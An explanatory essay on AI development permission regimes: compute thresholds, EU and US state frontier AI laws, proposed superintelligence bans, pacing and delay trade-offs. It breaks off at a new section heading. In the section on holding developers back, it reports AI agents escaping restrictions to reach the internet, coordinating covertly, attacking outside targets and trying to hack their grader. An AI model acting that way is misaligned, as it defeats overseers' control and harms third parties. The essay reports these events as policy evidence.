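# Should capability thresholds decide who may develop advanced AI?

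## What permission to develop AI means, and what the law requires now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about whether frontier developers should need official permission to develop these models, as builders of nuclear power stations do for their work. Suppose a company is about to train a model more capable than any before it. Must it ask anyone for permission, and what would it have to show to get it?

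People give three main answers to the question of who may develop advanced AI. Some would hold every developer back until society can govern what they are building. Others would grant a development licence, meaning official permission to train the system, to developers who can show they are fit to manage the risk. A third group would require no permission and rely on other rules to deal with harm.

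The law today is closest to the third answer. As of December 2026, the frontier AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all let a developer train a model without an official's consent, but require it to disclose information. This outcome looked less certain in 2023. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was then openly arguing for licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

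### The threshold and the fitness test

Any rule that requires permission to develop AI must settle when it applies and who gets permission. The threshold sets the level of capability above which the rule applies. The fitness test determines who gets permission by assessing the developer or, for those who would hold everyone back, the society that has to live with the result. People often confuse the two because "dangerous AI should need a licence" sounds like a complete proposal, even though it doesn't specify who should get a licence.

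Ideally, the law would set a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so lawmakers have mostly substituted the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can work out in advance.

A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To train it, engineers run data through the model, measure how far its output is from what they wanted, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. All of it is arithmetic. Each addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the sum of all of them is the training compute. It is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer. (The confusingly similar FLOPS, operations per second, is a speed.)

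A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one). A model with 400 billion weights that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) operations, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold in European law and below the 10^26 threshold in the American states' laws. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while a hundred thousand such chips running without interruption would need just under twelve days.

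Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers for practical reasons. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a yearly review of its own definitions. Reviewers must consider whether developers can know before training starts that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does fairly well on all three criteria, but how closely it tracks danger is contested.

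New York's RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act defines its threshold far more fully than its test of a developer's fitness. Under a section set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), from 1 January 2027 no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. On its face, this is a permission rule that covers training as well as deployment. The threshold is more than 10^26 operations for the model and more than $500 million in revenue the previous year for the company.

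To file, the company gives the names it trades under, its office addresses, a list of its principal owners and three contacts, and it pays a share of the cost of running the scheme. The section does not require it to describe its safety staff, security or past conduct, and officials have no ground under it to reject a filing. Other parts of the act impose safety duties, but a developer's right to train does not depend on having met them. The section's own penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day on top of the unpaid fees, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue that brings a company under the rule.

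### From disclosure to prohibition

A rule can apply to training, to release, to the developer or to the use of a model. Training is the earliest point, and the only one at which a rule can prevent a dangerous model from existing. That matters if the model could do harm before release, for instance if someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of it. At release, officials have a model to test, but a rule about release doesn't cover what a company does with the model privately. California's act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer could use a new model for its own research for months without deploying it. The act partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use.

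Some rules apply to developers based on their size, owners or record. Others restrict particular uses of AI, no matter who built the model. The EU's AI Act, for example, has separate chapters on prohibited practices and high-risk systems.

Rules also differ in how much they allow an official to stop. From weakest to strongest:

1. Disclosure: the developer publishes or files information, and carries on.
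2. Audit: an outsider checks what the developer has done, and the developer carries on with the findings on record.
3. Deployment approval: the developer may train the system but may not release it until an official agrees.
4. Development licence: the developer may not begin training until an official agrees.
5. Prohibition: nobody may train the system, whatever they can show.

The biggest step on this ladder is from audit to approval, because from there up an official can refuse permission. The fitness test also becomes necessary at that step, since the official needs a standard for refusing an application. An outright prohibition needs no such standard while it lasts, but anyone who wants it to end eventually has to specify the conditions for lifting it.

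American legislators have proposed some stricter controls that did not become law. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, the so-called kill switch, and would also have put duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 prohibited frontier models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review's summary, but the final text does not. Drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE required outside evaluation, but the final versions do not. In New York, the requirement was dropped after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition.

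Industry pressure is part of the explanation, but there is also a more respectable reason. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi (2026) describes a dilemma about evidence. A government that acts early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed. Disclosure laws are meant to produce the evidence needed to write better rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a decent argument for starting with disclosure, but it doesn't establish that disclosure is enough, and Ziosi says plainly that regulation should not end with SB 53.

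### The rules in force at the end of 2026

Five sets of rules matter most to a company that wants to offer a frontier model widely. California, New York and Illinois have statutes that share much of their wording. The EU has its AI Act, and China has its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services.

| Rule | Applies from | What it covers | Before or during training | Before release |
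|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for these duties | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission | Risk assessment and mitigation; no approval |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework | Published report, on the day of release at the latest |
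| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | Published safety framework; disclosure statement and fee | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | As in California | Disclosure statement and fee; later a published framework | As in California |
| China's Interim Measures | August 2023 | Public generative AI services; no compute threshold | No licence | Security assessment and filing for services that could sway public opinion |

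The European rule is based on capability, with training compute as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge's account of the Commission's guidelines, a developer above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not pose such a risk. The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the Commission or the developer has to make the case about a model's risk. The act itself sets the threshold, which is meant to capture the most advanced models. A handful of companies were making such models when the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) came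 out. The Commission can amend the threshold and lists it as under review.

Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. The notice may therefore arrive during training, but the developer does not have to pause for a reply. The developer must also assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model against intrusion, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Most developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. A developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate means of complying, under a provision quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. This is the closest the EU comes to judging a developer's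 fitness, and the developer may train its model in the meantime.

The EU's threshold also covers many more models than the American one. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch can count only models whose compute it can estimate, so the real numbers are probably higher.

California's SB 53 was the first of the three states' laws to take effect, on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It centres on the "frontier AI framework", a document in which a large developer describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve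 a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

The developer decides in this framework which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do if it finds them. It must follow the framework once it is published, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. These penalties make the framework stronger than a voluntary promise, but the state is still holding each company to the company's own standard. A developer can comply while promising and doing little, as long as it covers the required topics and does not mislead anyone.

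Developers in California must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger to the authorities.

Under the act, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but had less than $500 million in revenue the year before is a frontier developer, but not a "large" one. It must publish a short report on each new model and report incidents to the state, but it does not need a safety framework, and the civil penalties in the act's main chapter apply only to large frontier developers. New York's attorney general can likewise seek the main fines only from large developers. The legislature meant to spare small companies behind the frontier, but revenue is an imprecise way to identify them. A start-up with billions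 from investors and no sales yet could train the most capable model in the world and still fall into this lighter category.

New York's law is stricter in places. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million for a repeat violation. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication. The office is the only part of the scheme that could develop into stronger regulation. According to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026), it got its first full-time employee in September 2026, and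 the governor said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a kill switch.

The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

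Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of each large developer, which neither of the other two states does (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the audit requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill is formally called, also copies New York's filing rule and 72-hour deadline. The auditor must have experience with people who know frontier model safety, may have no financial interest in the developer, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

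The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. The auditor does not judge whether the framework is good or whether the developer should be training such a model. An unfavorable audit does not by itself stop the developer's work, but it exposes the developer to publicity and perhaps to a penalty, which the Daily Herald put at up to $3 million per violation when the bill was before the governor.

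China is the exception, at the point of release. Its Interim Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice the filing works as deployment approval, because regulators examine the service and can decline to register it. The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory there can train a model of any size without a licence under these rules. The requirements depend on a service's potential influence on the public rather than its capability, so a modest public chatbot needs the assessment even though a far more powerful private system does not. Much of what the authorities examine is content, including text that might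 incite people against the state, so the measures largely address a different concern from the American and European thresholds.

The United States had no federal counterpart to the state laws when CSIS surveyed the field in June 2026, although the federal government intervened over particular model releases that year. The state laws may not last in their present form. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws. Under one of its clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

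## The case for holding every developer back until society can govern the technology

People who want to hold every developer back think nobody is yet fit to build AI far more capable than humans, because the knowledge and institutions to control such a system do not exist. They do not usually claim that a particular company is reckless. On their view, a development licence would be pointless for now, since even the most careful company could not honestly qualify for one.

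Advocates of holding every developer back until society can govern advanced AI disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some want to prohibit the most dangerous systems outright. Others want pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work and governance can keep up. Both camps draw on a worry about technology that people had long before frontier models existed.

### Power and wisdom

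The philosopher Hans Jonas turned this worry into a moral argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that earlier ethics dealt mostly with actions whose effects were close at hand, so a decent person could foresee enough to act well. Modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born, but our ability to predict those effects has not kept up. Jonas concluded that we have a duty to investigate technology's possible long-term effects. Where forecasts conflict over something as grave as human survival, he thought we should give more weight to the gloomier one. He accepted that people may gamble with their own fortunes, but not with humanity's existence.

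That last rule is still central to the moral case for holding back. But someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology, so a rule always based on the worst forecast would forbid far too much. The rule should therefore apply only when there is evidence that the catastrophe is a serious possibility.

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that humans had become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise". One of his examples was that a system that can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth can also push a harmless one onto it. Sagan thought large impacts were so rare that misuse was the bigger danger in the near term, so he wanted astronomers to keep searching for asteroids while governments held off building the means to move them. He was recommending that nobody, however well-meaning, build a useful technology yet. Waiting carried little risk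 in that case because a large asteroid was very unlikely to arrive in the next few decades, whereas holding back AI might delay cures for diseases that are killing people today.

The physicist Max Tegmark helped found the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, Tegmark (2016) describes a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. Wisdom could safely lag in the past because people learned from their mistakes, inventing fire extinguishers after fire and seat belts after cars. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology or very capable AI, people might not survive the first mistake to learn from it, so the wisdom has to come first.

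Tegmark also explained why the gap tends to widen. Breakthroughs make further breakthroughs easier, which speeds up the technology. Wisdom grows more slowly because of bad incentives. Each company or country does what is best for itself given what the others are doing, and they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Economists call this a bad Nash equilibrium. In 2016 he proposed speeding up wisdom through social science and technical safety research, and he did not ask anyone to slow the technology down.

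In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, at about one in six. He put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI that does not share human aims at one in ten, and by all natural causes together at about one in 10,000. These are one informed person's judgments, since nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened. Ord, too, was more interested in speeding up protective technologies than in slowing dangerous ones.

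The best-known image comes from another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans facing very advanced AI are like small children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put the bomb down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult to fetch. Bostrom thought the chance that all of them would put it down was almost negligible. His image supports holding back, but it also raises a serious objection, because holding back requires everyone to comply.

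### The argument step by step

These writers emphasise different things, but their ideas fit together into one argument:

1. Empirical: AI is becoming more powerful faster than governance capacity is growing. (Governance capacity is a society's ability to notice, understand, limit and repair the harms of a technology.)
2. Empirical: above some level of capability, a single failure could do permanent damage on a vast scale, so nobody could learn from it and try again.
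3. Empirical: no company or government can currently show that a system above that level would be safe.
4. Empirical: a delay would lead to better safety methods and institutions, and enough developers would observe it to make it worthwhile.
5. Moral: nobody may expose everyone else to a serious risk of permanent catastrophe when waiting could greatly reduce that risk.
6. Conclusion: nobody should build systems above that level until society can govern them.

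Premise 3 makes the argument apply to every developer. If one company could show that its system would be safe, the argument would support giving that company a licence. Premise 1 is the most famous, though whether governance must keep pace with power is open to dispute.

Supporters' best recent evidence comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 of the company's AI agents worked out how to reach the internet. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break their restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. The agents attacked outside targets without being asked to, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them.

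The incident supports premise 3 well, because a leading developer did not know what its own system was doing. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so people could learn from it in the ordinary way. The link to catastrophe is a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be terrible, but well short of extinction.

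### Prohibition

Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would impose a permanent ban and a temporary pause and create a new federal department, each covering a different set of systems.

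The ban covers both building and deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill text gives two definitions. The first is any system that outperforms human thinking in most domains or tasks, and the second is any system that could work out how to destroy humanity, or strip it of power, and then do so.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, set a lower bar. It included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and Axios reports that the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that equals human reasoning. Under the summary's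 wording, the permanent ban might have covered a product released that day. The later wording makes this less likely, but someone would still have to decide what counts as "most domains" and which humans to compare the system with.

The pause is easier to apply because it relies on a training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations, the figure at which European law presumes systemic risk. Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

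The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders combines two of the main answers to the question of who may develop AI. It would ban everyone from developing superintelligence, and below that level it would grant charters, which are effectively development licences, to developers judged fit. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment.

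Roll Call also reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign. Because current models can already deceive, a literal ban on any system with that capacity could remove existing products from the market, while a warning sign might only lead to an inspection.

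Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

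AI companies have promised something similar to what the sponsors propose, which is a good answer to the complaint that the proposal is extreme. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying in 2025 that they would stop development if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely, and quotes a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to pause scaling in comparable circumstances. But these promises are a weak restraint, because each company interprets its own while its competitors carry on. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) names a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters.

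The bill has little chance of passing in its current form, according to Cappelletti. Republicans control Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. If the bill has not become law when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Roll Call reports that even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and called for a more measured approach.

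The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, of October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. It does not define consensus or say who would judge whether the public had agreed. If a sizeable minority of scientists remained unconvinced, the prohibition could last indefinitely. That would suit people who think the danger is extreme, but they should be open about wanting a prohibition that might never end.

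The second, more technical proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about AI. It drafts terms for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill, and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. Because the two countries do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used. Today's AI applications would remain available. The researchers admit that the political will does not yet exist, and that better training methods could weaken the agreement by letting people do more with less computation.

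By comparison, the pause in the Sanders bill would end once the regulator is operating, which is a surprisingly undemanding condition. A department can hire staff and publish rules without anyone learning how to control a more capable system. The permanent ban would remain, but the bill would not make developers of systems below it wait until society is wise enough. This makes the pause more practical but much weaker than the argument that inspired it.

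### Pacing

Amodei used to think slowing AI made little sense. He recalls that when people called for a pause in 2023, it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so he compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models give researchers plenty to study.

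He changed his mind because of the OpenAI incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones. He says this is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that AI could outrun our ability to understand and control it.

The September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

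In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes several of them in detail. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Amodei had already proposed in June that the government be able to block commercial releases that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, and the November principles would extend this power to internal training and deployment.

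Pacing also includes a form of permission, because officials could stop a developer's training even though it would not need their consent to begin. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government this power, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work on the public's behalf.

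The speed limit is the most original of the five principles. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Until it ended, the developer would have to rely on older models for its research. This should matter more as AI takes over more of the research, because using an older model slows a laboratory more when AI does most of the thinking than when people do.

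Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has delayed a pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model, by six weeks. Lifland estimates how long such measures would delay two milestones. The table gives the median delays if developers kept the measures in place throughout the period of rapid progress, with the longer wait starting in January 2027.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
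|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland's group estimates that the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though it suspects the forecasting model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company is postponing one product of that research without slowing most of the work behind it. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty that nobody has tested against a real waiting period, but they suggest that Anthropic's voluntary steps are mainly useful as practice. The effect on the first milestone is about as long as the wait, so a developer that wanted to gain years would probably have to wait far longer.

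Employees of several frontier laboratories have also raised the issue of pacing AI development in an open letter. Outside rules are important because a company that waits alone may lose customers and staff to one that does not, which is the kind of trap Tegmark described in 2016.

### California's attempt to set a speed limit

On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would turn pacing into law. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a co-sponsor. The bill is only a proposal, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026).

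The bill's main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer". According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this is a company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. From 1 April 2027, such a company could use only a certain percentage of its computing power for that research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also have to wait before using a new frontier model to automate its research. During the wait, it could sell the model to customers, evaluate it, train it further or use it for safety and security. The wait runs from the last change to the model's weights, so further training would restart it.

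Customers might therefore use a model for months before its own developer could use it to build a successor. The bill allows this because it targets the feedback loop between one generation of models and the next, and leaves other uses of AI mostly alone. The two limits complement each other because the compute cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would have its greatest effect once AI did most of the research.

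Under a bill, California's Office of Emergency Services could, from July 2027, require companies to devote a minimum amount of computing power to safety or limit the rate of progress in other ways. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, notes in *RTFB* (2026) that the limits could extend to absolute caps on capability. He endorses the bill but says he would not have done so a year earlier, when he would have worried more about clumsy or overly aggressive enforcement. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bill. One OpenAI employee has mixed feelings because he dislikes caps on the share of computing power.

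The percentage for the cap and the length of the wait will largely determine whether the bill has any effect, and it does not yet specify either. Lifland and colleagues think it might gain a year or so, on quite optimistic assumptions. Their criticisms are more telling because they support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

Lifland and colleagues worry most about the bill's threshold, which exempts models trained with less than 10^25 operations from both limits. Training methods are improving so fast that a new model just under the threshold may outperform a larger one from several months earlier. A company could therefore do its research with a series of new, smaller models, and the waiting period would barely slow it. This is a serious flaw because the progress the bill is meant to slow would also make its threshold obsolete. Lifland and colleagues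 recommend removing or revising the exemption.

Enforcement would also be slow. Companies would have to publish reports on how they allocate their computing power, but independent verification would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap took effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. Each developer could choose how to measure its operations. A start-up could also use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might then reach the large developer. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or an unspecified percentage of global revenue if that was higher.

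The bill may also come too late. One member of the AI Futures Project puts his median estimate for when AI will fully automate AI research at May 2027, a month after the limits would start. Congress could also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft federal law, not yet formally introduced, that would block for three years any state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models.

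Mowshowitz also mentions California's SB 11, introduced the same day, which would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a package that would include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for shutting down unsafe systems in an emergency.

### A year or two, or many years

Amodei rejects the stronger form of holding back, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

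The AI Futures Project disagrees about how long "the right choices" would take. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would need many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a slowdown probably requires an international agreement. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

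Amodei and Lifland are closer on China than they may seem, since Amodei wants coordination and Lifland would go back to building if it failed. They differ most over how quickly researchers can learn to control very capable systems. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Lifland does not think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI helping with the research. A domestic speed limit could be enough if Amodei is right, but it would mostly postpone the danger if Lifland is.

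Neither side has shown that its estimate is correct, and there may be no way to do so in advance. But the burden of proof falls more heavily on Amodei, because he proposes to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, fairly criticises him for asserting, with little argument, that careful work can make the risk very small. Anthropic's whole strategy depends on that claim. The company hopes to lead the field and draw competitors towards better safety practices, but Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. A unilateral pause is also a gamble. It gives up part of the American lead in the hope that China will respond, and Lifland's fallback plan would then begin with a smaller lead.

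Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to pace AI development. Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that goes into AI research. A capability threshold targets the danger directly, but someone has to judge whether the safety measures are adequate, and Lifland does not yet trust anyone to do this reliably. A compute cap requires less judgment but slows harmless research along with the dangerous kind.

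### What delay would cost people alive now

Every version of holding developers back would delay the technology's benefits, a drawback that supporters often mention only briefly. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a delay of several years would mean many people die who could have lived.

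Nick Bostrom, whose bomb metaphor did much to support the case for holding back, has since made the fullest argument about the harm of delay. People who fear AI often compare building it to Russian roulette, as an activist quoted by Newsweek did in December. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom says it is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive today will otherwise die, mostly of ageing and disease, and superintelligence might prevent that.

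His simplest calculation considers only people alive today. Suppose the average person has 40 years left. If AI kept everyone so healthy that they died only at the rate of young adults in rich countries today, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Building it then raises life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97 per cent.

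This result compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but hardly anyone who wants a delay proposes never building it. The better comparison is between building it now and building it later, when it might be safer. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent. If the risk of catastrophe today is 20 per cent, and we ignore the ordinary life people would enjoy while they waited, a year's delay is worth it for the average living person if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to bring the risk below about 14 per cent.

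These conditions are not very demanding. A short delay easily meets them if a year or two of research would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei thinks. A long delay meets them if safety research keeps making progress, but not if the progress comes early and then stops. In Bostrom's fuller models, which also account for factors such as quality of life and a preference for earlier benefits, the best course is often to move quickly to very capable systems and then pause briefly before full deployment. During that pause, researchers would have the actual system to study. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

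A delay would harm some people more than others. A healthy 20-year-old can wait a decade at little personal risk, but people with a terminal illness and many 85-year-olds cannot. If we give extra weight to those who are worst off, as many moral philosophers would, the best delay becomes shorter.

Supporters of holding back can object to the surgery comparison because a patient consents to an operation, whereas a company that builds superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including people who have refused. Jonas's rule against staking humanity's existence forbids this even if the average outcome is favourable. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out future generations. Counting them makes a long wait look much better, because they would lose everything in a catastrophe and comparatively little from a delay.

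A delay need not stop medical progress, either. Casar stressed that the Sanders bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. The loss to medicine would therefore be whatever more powerful models could do that existing and smaller ones cannot. Nobody knows how large that loss would be, but someone with an illness that current models cannot help to cure could die because of the delay.

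## The case for licensing developers who show they can manage the risk

Supporters of licensing agree that some AI systems could be too dangerous to leave to each company's own judgment. But they think a company should be allowed to build them once it has proved to someone outside the company that it can keep its model secure, test it properly and limit its use. In their view, people can then have the benefits of AI without waiting for the whole of society to become wiser.

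### Why permission would have to come first

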